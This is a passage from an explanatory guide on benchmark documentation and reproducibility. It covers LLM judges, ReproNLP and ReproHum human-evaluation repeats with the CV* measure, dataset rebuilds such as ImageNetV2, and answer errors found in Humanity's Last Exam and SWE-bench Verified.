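Dataset creators should also report the number of runs and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Sunkavalli ran each judge at least three times per essay. One or two runs were enough for a consistent score, and more runs did not make it more accurate. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge agreed less closely with a trained human rater than a second trained rater did. Reporting the average of ten runs therefore shows that a score is stable, but not that it is accurate.

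What makers should do about retirement depends on how they use the judge. If it produced the reference labels once, the saved outputs are a sufficient record, and the benchmark still works after the model disappears. If the judge scores every new system, its retirement breaks the benchmark, because nobody can score a new system on the old scale. An open-weight judge avoids most of this problem. Makers who prefer a hosted judge can plan for the change:

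1. Keep a fixed set of items with human scores, and score it again on a schedule. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the smallest needed about 100.
2. Score the set with both versions before the old one disappears.
3. Check whether the new scores are still spread out, whether the items keep their order, and how far the average has moved.
4. Adjust the scores if only the average has moved. If the order has changed, score every system again with the new judge. If most scores are identical, don't use it.

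The last two steps come from Zhang and Yang, whose test takes about 200 calls to the model. They set its thresholds after seeing some of their data, though the test then gave the right diagnosis for an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Adjustment with 100 human-scored essays let Sunkavalli remove the false 133-point decline, but the judges still disagreed with the human scores on individual essays.

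### Using models to check a disputed human result

ReproNLP is a series of projects in which research teams repeat published human evaluations. In earlier rounds, two repeats of the same study sometimes contradicted each other, and the organisers had no way to decide between them. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, added a check with language models, which they ran whenever a repeat contradicted the original study or another repeat:

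1. Use as many different models as there were human raters per item.
2. Turn the human instructions into the prompt with as few changes as possible, removing only parts such as the consent form and time limits.
3. Put the rating scale into words, specify the answer format, and tell the model to add nothing else.
4. Extract the answers with a fixed pattern. If some don't fit, read a random 10% of each model's outputs and write new patterns.
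5. Assign random answers to any items that are still unreadable.
6. Combine the answers by the same rule as the original study.

The procedure relies on the original records, because without the full instructions and a description of the interface, the organisers would have had to invent the prompt. Step 5 also needs to be reported with a number, because random answers to a yes/no question pull a system's error rate towards 50%.

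One disputed study came from Tal August and colleagues (2022). Two people per item had checked whether computer-generated definitions of scientific terms contained errors. The table gives the share of definitions that both raters flagged, followed by the share that at least one flagged:

| System | Original raters | Repeat | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% / 38% | 57% / 78% | 25% / 68% |
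| GeDi | 33% / 52% | 51% / 78% | 35% / 75% |
| DExperts | 67% / 86% | 54% / 78% | 85% / 98% |

The models ranked the three systems in the same order as the original raters under both rules, while the repeat found little difference between the systems. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original study is probably closer to the truth. They add that the repeat may have been just as careful, but its raters may have been unusual.

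The table supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. With three systems, a random order would match the original order one time in six. Under the looser rule, the models' percentages were closer to the repeat's than to the original's. The two models also disagreed a lot. For SVM, exactly one of the two models flagged 43% of definitions (68% minus 25%), compared with 22% for the original raters and 21% for the repeat.

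The check was also inconclusive in a second dispute, over how well rewritten sentences kept their meaning. In a third, about two summarisation systems, the models matched the original study and one of two repeats, but they gave the systems nearly tied average ranks of 1.33 and 1.35.

Even close agreement among models would not show whose ratings were right. Different models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes, so three matching verdicts may be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Yang and colleagues found that asking the same judge repeatedly adds little when its errors are correlated.

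Model judges can also agree with one another, and often with people, without assessing quality, if they all favour the same surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), simple programs that looked only at the surface form of answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

Models may also have seen the original study during training, which would make their ratings poor independent evidence. The ReproNLP check contains no direct evidence of this, but it is plausible for papers that have been online for years. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen could identify 29% of their research proposals, up from 12% for the older version.

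When models agree with each other but not with a study, that is a good reason to examine the study more closely, perhaps by collecting votes from more people, but not to discard it.

### Proposals for reporting model judges

*Who Annotates in NLP?* ends by calling for standards for machine annotation like those for human annotation. These standards would cover the exact model and version, the prompts and decision rules, how much context the model received, the sampling settings, and how researchers validated the labels and traced them to evidence.

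*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It groups 45 questions into five cards, on the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. The questions cover the model's version and date of access, the prompt, how the score is computed, and plans for maintaining or retiring the system. They also cover which models and prompts the makers tried before choosing one. This matters because a team that tries 20 prompts and reports the one that best matches human votes will probably overstate how well its judge works on new items.

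Chehbouni and colleagues drew the questions from earlier research and did not test whether the cards improve evaluations. As with the templates for human ratings, makers can answer every question without releasing the judge's outputs.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) presents VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for studies that test a model's abilities. The checklist covers the models being tested, not the judge, but the audit behind it is still relevant because a judge's record needs the same details. Only 18.4% of the full-text papers examined gave the date of testing, and only 21.2% of the papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on.

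Benchmark makers can describe a model judge with an LLJ Card and publish its prompt and outputs as files. Publishing the outputs is manageable, since Zhang and Yang released all 14,882 of their judge calls and Sunkavalli released 110,571. The strongest reason for withholding human votes is to protect the raters' identities, which doesn't apply to a model. Makers can treat a model's outputs on private test items like other private votes.

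## Repeating a collection from its documentation

Good records should let a stranger repeat a collection. ReproHum, a project of about 20 language-technology labs, is the largest attempt to do this. The labs repeated human evaluations, in which people judge the output of systems such as summarisers, rather than the labeling of benchmark items. Both depend on guidelines, training, interfaces and raw votes, so the labs met most of the problems that anyone repeating a benchmark's collection would face.

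### From 177 papers to six experiments

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* how the project looked for experiments to repeat. They searched papers published in the ACL's main conference and its journal from 2018 to 2022 for the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They then excluded long-running studies, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, studies that would cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters, and papers that only discussed human evaluation.

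| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Search results | 177 |
| Suitable for repeating | 116 |
| Authors replied to an email | 45 (39% of 116) |
| Authors supplied enough detail to continue | 20 |
| Every required detail clear for at least one experiment | 15 (13% of 116) |

Another team could have repeated fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable studies from public information alone. In 37 papers, the project team couldn't tell what kind of people the raters were, and in 59 it couldn't tell how many there were.

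The team therefore asked the authors for the outputs that raters had judged, the interface, details of the raters and the total cost. Even the authors who helped had incomplete records. The 20 papers contained 28 experiments, and the team had to ask further questions about 26 of them, usually in several rounds. In some cases it never learned how many raters took part, what practice items they saw, whether they had to be native speakers, or which outputs they had judged. Some answers also changed what a paper meant, because several "expert annotators" turned out to be graduate students or colleagues of the authors.

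Authors who replied but couldn't help most often said that they had left their position, usually as a graduate student, and that nobody had kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share theirs for business reasons. The other 71 authors never answered. Reiter, a member of the project, suspects in the blog post *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* that many researchers see papers mainly as entries on a CV. That may be true of some, but others may not have replied because they were busy or their email address no longer worked. Publishing the files with the paper would have solved the problem in every case except the commercial ones.

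The papers are a few years old, and most predate the current conference rules. Reporting has probably improved since, but Mei and colleagues found it still inadequate in papers from 2024 and 2025.

### What the labs found when they looked closely

The team chose six experiments and found flaws in five. Reiter reports that a partner lab soon found a flaw in the sixth. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) describe the flaws in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* but don't name the papers, because they think such mistakes are probably common and don't want to punish the few authors who shared their files.

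One flaw was that the researchers discarded any rating more than one median absolute deviation (a measure of how far ratings typically lie from their median) from the item's median. The usual cut-off is three. Suppose four raters score a sentence 1, 1, 2 and 0. The median is 1 and the median absolute deviation is 0.5, so the researchers' rule keeps only ratings between 0.5 and 1.5. The two remaining ratings are identical, which makes the raters appear to agree perfectly. The usual cut-off would keep all four. The lab discovered the flaw only because it had the raw ratings and couldn't reproduce the published figures from them.

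In another experiment, raters scored every sentence of a text by typing a list of numbers into one spreadsheet cell, and some entered only two scores for a three-sentence text. One team kept only the votes of the rater it considered most experienced. Another team reported twice as many items as it had used.

Published code can mislead a team that tries to repeat a collection. In one case, a script that prepared a rating task loaded one system's output twice and left out another system. The authors explained that the script had been correct when they ran the experiment, and that they had introduced the mistake later, while documenting their code. A team that followed the published files would have compared the wrong systems.

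Publishing records can also make a study look worse than one that hides its data. Thomson and colleagues cite a check of medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, which found flaws in 44% of the trials with data on individual patients and in 2% of those without. Presumably the trials without such data were no better, and the checker had less to examine. Similarly, if outsiders have found mistakes in a benchmark with public votes and none in one without, that is weak evidence about which is more reliable.

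### Working out CV* for two scores

The labs have reported their results through ReproNLP, which ran under that name from 2023 to 2025. Its main measure is CV*, which Belz defines as:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s* ÷ m

Here n is the number of scores, m is their average and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. The correction matters because researchers usually have only two or three scores to compare, and the ordinary formula underestimates the spread when there are so few.

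In a study by Yao and colleagues (2022), for example, raters judged the readability of computer-generated questions and answers about children's stories on a scale from 1 to 5. The main system scored 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in a repeat.

1. Shift the scale so that it starts at zero. The scores become 3.71 and 2.85.
2. Take the average, 3.28, and the gap, 0.86.
3. Work out the ordinary standard deviation, which for two scores is the gap divided by √2, or 0.608.
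4. Correct it. With two scores, the ordinary figure is on average only 0.798 of the true value (the exact factor is √(2/π)), so s* is 0.608 ÷ 0.798 = 0.762.
5. Put the numbers into the formula: 100 × 1.125 × 0.762 ÷ 3.28 = 26.14.

With two scores, the corrections nearly cancel out, so the first step, the shift, makes more difference. Without it, the same two scores would give 20.0. Belz introduced the shift because a scale from 1 to 7 and a scale from 0 to 6 offer raters the same choices but would otherwise give different results.

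The ReproNLP organisers call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the repeats they had collected, so "good" is relative to other human evaluations. By comparison, the seven weighings of the museum's neck ring, including the weight of the dirt, have a CV* of 2.61.

CV* is unreliable with two scores, and Belz recommends at least three. For one pair of clarity ratings, the standard deviation was 0.583 and its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.75 to 3.92, although a standard deviation can't be negative. CV* also exaggerates differences between small numbers. In one study where raters counted repetitions in generated text, one system's count rose from 0 to 9 in the repeat and another's rose from 0 to 13. Both changes give a CV* of 199.4, the highest value possible with two scores.

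The formula isn't limited to human ratings. *RecourseBench* (2026) uses it for reruns of algorithms that advise people how to change an automated decision.

### What the ReproNLP labs found

Each lab repeated one part of a study, meaning one question about one set of outputs. The organisers gave it the materials and clarifications they had obtained from the original authors, and the lab filled in a HEDS form before it began. It was not allowed to contact the authors or any other lab repeating the same study. Most studies were to have two repeats.

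The table gives some results from the 2024 report, *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), and the 2025 report by Belz and colleagues. The last column counts the pairs of systems that ranked in the same order as in the original study.

| What raters did | Raters: original, then repeats | Average CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
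| Pick the most and least informative of four summaries | 7, 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Rate clarity from 1 to 7 | 60, 60 | 3.44 | 12 of 15 |
| Choose which of two rewordings is closer in meaning | Unknown, 120, 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6, twice |
| Rate readability from 1 to 5 (Yao) | 5, 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Rate how well meaning is preserved, from 0 to 100 | 6, 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Rate how informative a meeting summary is, from 1 to 5 | 4, 4, 4 | 55.52 | 12 of 21 and 18 of 21 |
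| Decide whether a definition contains an error | 2, 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |
| Count repetitions | 2, 2 | 149.72 | 11 of 15 |

The rewording study by Hosking and Lapata (2021) is one of the clearest examples of a successful repeat. On a scale from −100 to 100, its best system scored 58 in the original and 57 in both repeats, and its worst scored −39 in the original and −46 and −45 in the repeats. Each of the six pairs of systems kept the same order in both repeats.

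The organisers later checked the definitions study, by August and colleagues, with language models. Only one of its three pairs of systems kept its order, which could easily happen by chance.

Other rows show that scores can change while rankings mostly hold. The readability ratings fell for every system in the 2025 repeat, but the order of the systems stayed the same. The counts of repetitions have the worst CV* in the table, although 11 of 15 pairs kept their order. The organisers have never seen scores stay very close while the ranking changed badly. A high CV* therefore matters less to people who only want to know which of two systems is better than to people who want to compare a new system with a published number.

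The repeat closest to a benchmark was of a labeled dataset. Sasidharan Nair and colleagues (2024) had new people label 1,348 comments in a mixture of Malayalam and English as positive, negative, mixed, neutral or not Malayalam. The new labelers marked 144 comments as "mixed feelings", up from 70, and 89 as "not Malayalam", down from 177. The team then trained and tested two classifiers on each set of labels. With only the labels changed, the average CV* was 47.7 for the scores of a simple classifier and 24.1 for those of BERT, a neural language model. BERT had the better overall score with both sets of labels.

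### What successful repeats have in common

Belz and colleagues' 2025 report lists 26 comparisons from three years. The shared features it identifies in studies that repeated well are more raters, fewer possible answers, and relative judgments, in which raters compare outputs instead of scoring them one at a time. The averages and medians here are calculated from the listed values.

| Feature | Comparisons | Average CV* | Median CV* |
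|---|---|---|---|
| Seven or more raters | 14 | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| Fewer than seven raters | 11 | 39.0 | 28.2 |
| At most three possible answers | 17 | 17.5 | 15.7 |
| More than three possible answers | 9 | 43.8 | 26.9 |
| Relative judgments | 11 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
| One output scored at a time | 10 | 23.1 | 18.2 |

(One comparison had four raters originally and 35 in the repeat, so it is missing from the first two rows. Comparisons that involved counting are missing from the last two.)

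The evidence is strongest for the number of raters. Thirteen of the 14 comparisons with at least seven raters have a CV* below 23. Only three comparisons with fewer raters have a CV* below 25, and all three come from a single study. This is a problem for the field, because the median number of raters in the papers that Mei and colleagues read was three.

The case for relative judgments is much weaker. Studies that used them have a lower average but a higher median than studies that scored outputs one at a time, so their advantage depends on a few very poor results among the latter.

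Part of the advantage may also come from how CV* is calculated. After the shift, scores from −100 to 100 become 0 to 200, and their average is about 100 if the systems are compared only with one another. A change from −5 to 5 then gives a CV* of 10. A change in an error rate from 15% to 25% is also ten points but gives a CV* of 50. The rankings are better evidence here, and they do favour the two studies in the table in which raters picked winners.

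All these patterns rest on 26 comparisons from about 18 papers. Some comparisons involve two scores and others three, which makes their values hard to compare. The features also tend to occur together. A study on a crowdsourcing platform usually has both many raters and simple questions, so the data can't show which of these helps. It would still be reasonable to use more raters and simpler questions, but not to expect a particular improvement in CV*.

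### Two older attempts to rebuild a dataset

Researchers have also tried to rebuild whole benchmarks. The best-known example is ImageNetV2, a new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built in 2019 by following the published procedure. They collected candidate photographs from the same website the original makers had used and showed them in grids to Mechanical Turk workers, who clicked on the ones that belonged to a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked on it.

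Recht and colleagues also had workers judge images from the old test set, so that they could choose new images with similar selection frequencies. Scores still dropped by 11% to 14%. When the team chose images with higher selection frequencies, most of the drop disappeared, and on the set with the most frequently selected images, the models did slightly better than on the original test set. Using a different rule to choose images from the same candidates and votes therefore changed scores by more than ten points.

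Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the original drop to noise in those votes. For example, suppose that ten workers judge each image, and that each worker has a 90% chance of selecting a clear image and a 50% chance of selecting an unclear one. Some images of both kinds will get exactly seven votes by chance, with a probability of 5.7% for a clear image and 11.7% for an unclear one.

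| | Old test set | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 80% | 40% |
| Unclear images | 20% | 60% |
| Share of images with seven clicks that are unclear | 34% | 75% |

If an old image and a new image each get seven clicks, they look equally good, but the new one is much more likely to be unclear. Matching images by clicks therefore produces a harder test set, even when the team follows the procedure exactly. After correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

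The correction requires knowing how the votes were distributed across all the candidate images, including the rejected ones, so it can't be applied to a benchmark that keeps only its final images and their labels.

The documentation of MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, has too little detail for anyone to repeat the procedure exactly. The digits came from a US government collection, but nobody kept a precise record of how they were cropped, resized and centred. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out these steps by trial and error. They processed the source images according to the published description, matched the results with the real MNIST digits, and adjusted their method until the two sets were almost identical.

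They also rebuilt 50,000 test digits that the makers had never distributed. Models' error rates on these differed slightly from those on the familiar 10,000, but the models ranked in broadly the same order, as with ImageNet. The reconstruction succeeded because the source images still existed. Nobody can recover lost votes in this way, because a majority label doesn't identify the people who chose it.

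### Is good documentation enough?

Most teams can't begin to repeat a collection without documentation, as ReproHum found with more than 95% of its suitable papers. Even a documented collection may not give the same result when repeated. The ReproNLP labs had much better information than an outsider usually gets, because the organisers had spent months questioning the original authors. Several repeats still failed, as did part of the machine-translation repeat for which Plátek and colleagues recovered the original interface.

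The studies with two repeats give some idea of why. The 2024 and 2025 reports contain seven:

- In three, both labs kept the original order of all the systems.
- In three, one lab's results supported the original ranking and the other's did not.
- In one, which compared the fluency of generated text, the two repeats resembled each other more than either resembled the original.

When two labs have the same files and get contradictory results, Belz and Thomson suggest that the choice of raters or the quality of the repeat may be responsible. Missing documentation is unlikely to be the main cause. In the readability study, for example, the main system originally scored 4.71. One team repeated the study in 2024 and got a close result, 4.52, but another team got 3.85 in 2025. The main system's CV* is 5.24 with the 2024 repeat and 26.14 with the 2025 repeat.

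In the fluency study, by contrast, if two labs agree with each other but not with the original, the original team may have done something it didn't record in the files. The pool of crowdworkers may also have changed in the meantime, which documentation can't prevent.

Raw votes can also be hard to use without the code that processed them. In one of the three studies with contradictory repeats, raters ranked explanations of fact-checks. Both labs recalculated the published averages from the original votes, but their results matched neither the published figures nor each other. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, found part of the reason. Some of the original raters had judged about 80 items and others only 39, with a few votes missing. When Loakman and Lin used only the 40 items that their own raters saw, the averages changed by just 0.01, so the mismatch was harmless. With the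 filtering code, neither lab would have had to work out why the averages differed.

Nobody has run a controlled trial of documentation, so the size of its benefit is unknown. The ReproNLP studies can't substitute for a trial, because the organisers could include only studies whose authors had supplied the details. A trial would not be difficult to design. An organiser could give some labs only the published paper and others the complete files for the same experiment, then compare how close each group came to the original results and how well the labs within each group agreed.

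ReproHum has become less strict about details. For the repeats reported in 2023, the organisers tried to resolve every uncertainty about the original experiment. They later gave this up, saying it was infeasible and that evaluations "should be robust to minor differences". From then on, when a detail was unclear, the labs proposed a sensible solution, and both labs repeating the study used it.

There are good reasons for this view. If a benchmark's ranking reverses because the raters used a drop-down menu instead of a text box, the ranking wasn't very useful, even if the text box was documented exactly. Loakman and Lin made this change, and the ranking stayed the same. In this sense, a repeat with small differences is a tougher and more useful test than an exact copy.

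It is hard to know which differences are minor. In the experiment by Otani and colleagues, screening raters by location lowered one image model's rating by almost a full point. Without a record of the original conditions, a team that fails to reproduce a result can't tell whether it changed something important or the original result was fragile. Small differences may also change the scores even if they don't change the ranking.

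It is not yet clear whether strictness helps. The 11 comparisons from the stricter 2023 round have a median CV* of 15.7, compared with 25.9 for the 15 later ones. But the two rounds covered different studies, and five of the 2023 comparisons came from one pair of researchers who had used more than 100 raters each time.

The organisers changed their minds mostly because recovering details years later takes much more effort than recording them during collection. It is therefore sensible for a benchmark's makers to write down even the details that shouldn't matter.

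### A test before release

Makers can find many of these problems early by asking an outsider to repeat a small part of the collection using only the files. In 2023, Belz and colleagues suggested a simpler version, in which a third party fills in the HEDS form to see where it gets stuck. They had noticed that authors often thought their descriptions were complete when readers could still misread them.

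The outsider should be someone who has never discussed the project with the makers, preferably from another lab, and should get exactly the files that the public will get. They then:

1. fill in a HEDS form from the files, leaving blank anything they can't find
2. run the published code on the vote table and check that it produces the published labels
3. start the interface, take the screening test and rate a few items, checking that the screen shows the right items
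4. recruit new raters by the documented rules and collect the documented number of votes on about 50 randomly chosen items
5. write down every question they wanted to ask the makers, without asking it

The second and third steps would have caught the discarded votes and the missing system that Thomson and colleagues describe. They also recommend automatic checks, such as a line of code that confirms the outputs in each comparison differ.

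The fourth step needs a standard for comparison, because even a perfect repeat won't match every label. Take the benchmark of offensive comments from earlier sections, with five votes per item, and suppose that its items are of three kinds:

| Share of items | Raters who would choose the more common answer | Chance that two groups of five give the same majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 99.8% |
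| 20% | 80% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 60% | 56.7% |

The expected match is 0.7 × 99.8% + 0.2 × 89.1% + 0.1 × 56.7%, or about 93%, so about 47 labels in a sample of 50 items should match. Getting 43 or fewer matches would happen by chance only about one time in 20, and getting 38 would almost certainly mean that something had changed. The makers can estimate the first two columns from their own votes, but only roughly with five votes per item.

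If few labels match, the makers can start with the outsider's list of questions. A question such as "Do quoted insults count?" points to a gap in the guidelines. If the outsider had no questions, the likelier causes are a different mix of raters or something the original raters learned during practice. The makers can look at the items whose labels changed, and may have to collect more votes before they decide whether the benchmark is ready.

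The test takes little time for simple items. At ten seconds a vote, about what the ChaosNLI raters took, 250 votes need about 42 minutes of rating, plus time for screening and practice. The outsider would probably need a day or two. The test takes far longer when each vote takes an expert half an hour, and ten items may then have to be enough.

A sample of 50 items can reveal a serious failure but not a small shift, and the platform or its workers may change in the five years after a successful test. No trial has shown that the test improves later repeats. The best argument for the test is that ReproHum's labs found a flaw in every experiment they prepared to run again. Makers who can't afford new raters can still do every step except the fourth.

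## Using the documentation to interpret a score

Most people who rely on a benchmark score want to know what they can conclude from it about a model, for example when a company announces that its new model scored 80%. A reader can ask seven questions about such a claim, and the answer to each should be in a particular document.

| Question | Where to look | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
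| What did people judge? | The items and screenshots of the interface | Assuming that people checked the answers when they only checked the questions |
| Who judged it? | Recruitment, screening and training records | Treating a quick check as an expert's considered opinion |
| Under which rules? | Rater guidelines and scoring code | Reading a correct answer in an unexpected format as a wrong one |
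| How reliable are the reference labels? | Raw votes, agreement scores and later audits | Blaming the model for errors in the answer key |
| Which items did the makers drop? | Exclusion rules and the rejected items | Generalising from the items that survived |
| Which version did the tester use? | The benchmark's change log and the tester's report | Comparing scores on different items |
| Which uses do the makers rule out? | The datasheet or card, and the paper's section on limitations | Reading a narrow test as a broad one |

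The scoring rule is easy to overlook, but it can mark correct answers wrong. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, took correct answers from DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and changed only the spelling or the way a date or time was written. Under DROP's official exact-match rule, the original answers scored 100% and the rewritten ones 33.3%. The confidence interval for the drop is wide (36 to 92 points). The test used only answers that can be written in more than one way, so a model's overall DROP score would fall by much less. A developer whose users write "colour" and "19:00" should read the scoring code before concluding that a model is bad at reading.

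Documentation often doesn't answer the last question. Nayeem and Rafiei checked the documentation of 16 datasets and benchmarks. All 16 described where the content came from, but none described, in a form readers could check, the people or settings the scores are meant to represent. The documentation for a medical benchmark built from professional exams may include the names of the exams but not whether a high score means anything for a clinic in another country. NeurIPS's 2026 rules should help, since they require authors to list the uses for which they have and have not established validity.

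Readers also depend on whoever ran the test to say which version was used. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score, so readers usually have no second figure to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

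### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions with short, checkable answers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, collected them from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. AI companies often cite HLE scores as evidence that their models have expert knowledge.

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to audit the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

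*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for reviewers, which show how wrong answers could get into the dataset. Reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a question's explanation if this would take more than five minutes. They had graduate degrees in their fields, but few people can confirm a research-level chemistry answer in that time. A reader who knew only that "experts reviewed every question" would reasonably have assumed a more thorough check.

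The rule for admitting questions made the problem worse. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, a question reached human reviewers only if several leading models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. A question with a wrong answer key passes easily, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

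An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong answer keys. The models' answers are marked wrong on all 50, and also on 140 of the 950 questions with correct keys. That sends 190 questions to the reviewers, a share close to the real pass rate. Of these, 26% have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the submissions. The reviewers then have to find those errors under the five-minute rule.

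Phan and colleagues responded to the audit in a later version of their paper. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the whole public set. They also had several experts review each question in a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. When they counted a question as disputed if even one expert objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They also argue that some answers come from contributors' own research experience, which a search of published papers can't confirm.

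Much of the dispute is therefore about how to combine the expert reviews. The makers' 18% and 25% come from the same reviews, and neither is the true error rate, because an expert who objects may have missed an old paper that settles the question, and experts who agree may share a misconception. Still, even an 18% error rate is high for someone using the benchmark to choose a model for laboratory work.

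These errors limit what a score can show. If the disputed answers, 15.4% of the total, were all wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. A model that scored well above that would probably have been exposed to the answer key. The margins of error on Scale Labs' leaderboard, about two percentage points either way, are the size expected from the number of questions alone, so they don't account for these errors. Even with those margins, the leaderboard's ranking rule puts five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% in joint second place.

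### Five sets of questions with nearly the same name

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since tried to repair the benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. They had outside experts check each question and answer, ran several leading models on each question eight times, and left the final decision to their own experts. They kept 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, which they released with a note on what kind of specialist each one needs.

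Only 668 HLE questions passed untouched, but the other 73% are not necessarily wrong. A question could fail because of an ambiguous phrase or a missing assumption, and the team left out any question with a serious risk of ambiguity. Ten of the 19 types of defect in its records concern the explanation rather than the question or the answer.

Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on HLE-Verified than on the original. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Corrections to the answer key probably explain much of the gain, but the procedure may also have favoured the models. The experts could see the models' answers, and models proposed some of the repairs. An expert who was unsure might have chosen the answer that several models shared. Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, which develops its own models and so, like any developer,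 has an interest in a benchmark that gives higher scores.

The makers of HLE have continued to revise it too, so a headline about "Humanity's Last Exam" could refer to any of these:

| Version | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-preview | Early 2025 | The first public release, about 2,700 questions |
| HLE | April 2025 | 2,500 questions, after the makers removed errors that the public had reported and questions that a web search could easily answer, and added some replacements |
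| FutureHouse's set | 2025 | A smaller set of vetted questions |
| HLE-Verified | February 2026 | 668 unchanged, 1,143 revised and 689 uncertain questions |
| HLE-Rolling | Latest release September 2026 | A version that the Center for AI Safety keeps correcting, with some easy questions replaced by harder ones |

A model could score lower on HLE-Rolling than on HLE without being any worse, because HLE-Rolling has harder questions. To interpret an HLE-Rolling score, readers need to know the release date, and to interpret an HLE-Verified score, they need to know whether it includes the 689 uncertain questions. Scores can also depend on the judge, because borderline answers can be marked right or wrong. Scale Labs uses a particular version of OpenAI's o3-mini to mark the answers, and it encourages other testers to name their judge and prompt.

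On the Scale Labs page, HLE's makers also say that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. A company that cites an HLE score as evidence that its model can replace scientists is ignoring this limit.

### SWE-bench Verified and the tasks that people screened

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs. The model gets a bug report from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code, and writes a fix. The fix then has to pass tests that the model can't see, which come from the developers' own fix. Raters have checked whether the tasks are fair, but they don't grade the model's work.

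OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first such review. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers, who had to pass a test based on 50 tasks its engineers had already labeled. The developers were not necessarily experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to study the code. OpenAI assigned three of them to each of 1,699 tasks. Each developer rated the task from 0 to 3 on two possible problems, a bug report that was too vague and tests that would reject valid fixes. OpenAI dropped any task that even one developer rated 2 or 3 on either problem, along with tasks that had other major problems.

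The filtering rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. Raters flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with some tasks flagged for both. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably overzealous. It published the rubric and all the ratings, so readers can apply a majority rule instead and see which tasks it would restore.

According to the published numbers, the screening also removed long tasks more often than short ones. OpenAI asked raters how long each fix would take a developer, and they estimated an hour or more for 377 of the 1,699 tasks, or about 22%. OpenAI put as many of these as it could into the final set of 500, but that was only 45. By these figures, about 12% of the long tasks passed the screening, compared with about 37% of the short ones. Long tasks may be more likely to have vague descriptions, or raters may find more to object to in a complicated change.

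Of the 500 tasks, 455 are short. A model could fail every long task and still score 91%, so the overall score is weak evidence of whether a model can handle a day's work. Since the difficulty ratings are public, a tester can report scores for short and long tasks separately.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. One reason was a second review:

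| | 2024 screening | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks reviewed | 1,699, chosen at random from the original benchmark | 138 of the 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts |
| Reviewers per task | 3 | At least 6 |
| Rule for a flawed task | Any reviewer reports a severe problem | A reviewer reports a problem and a second team confirms it |
| Share with flaws | 68.3% | 59.4% |

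OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. The figure is easy to misquote as the share of the whole benchmark that is flawed. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, which is where unfair tests would be concentrated. The other 362 tasks could have the opposite kind of flaw, such as tests that accept bad fixes, which an audit of failures would not find.

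Most of the 82 had tests that were too narrow or too wide. One narrow test imported a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. One wide test checked repairs for three bugs when the task description covered only one. Three reviewers had approved each of these tasks in 2024, which shows how hard such flaws are to spot before anyone has seen correct solutions fail.

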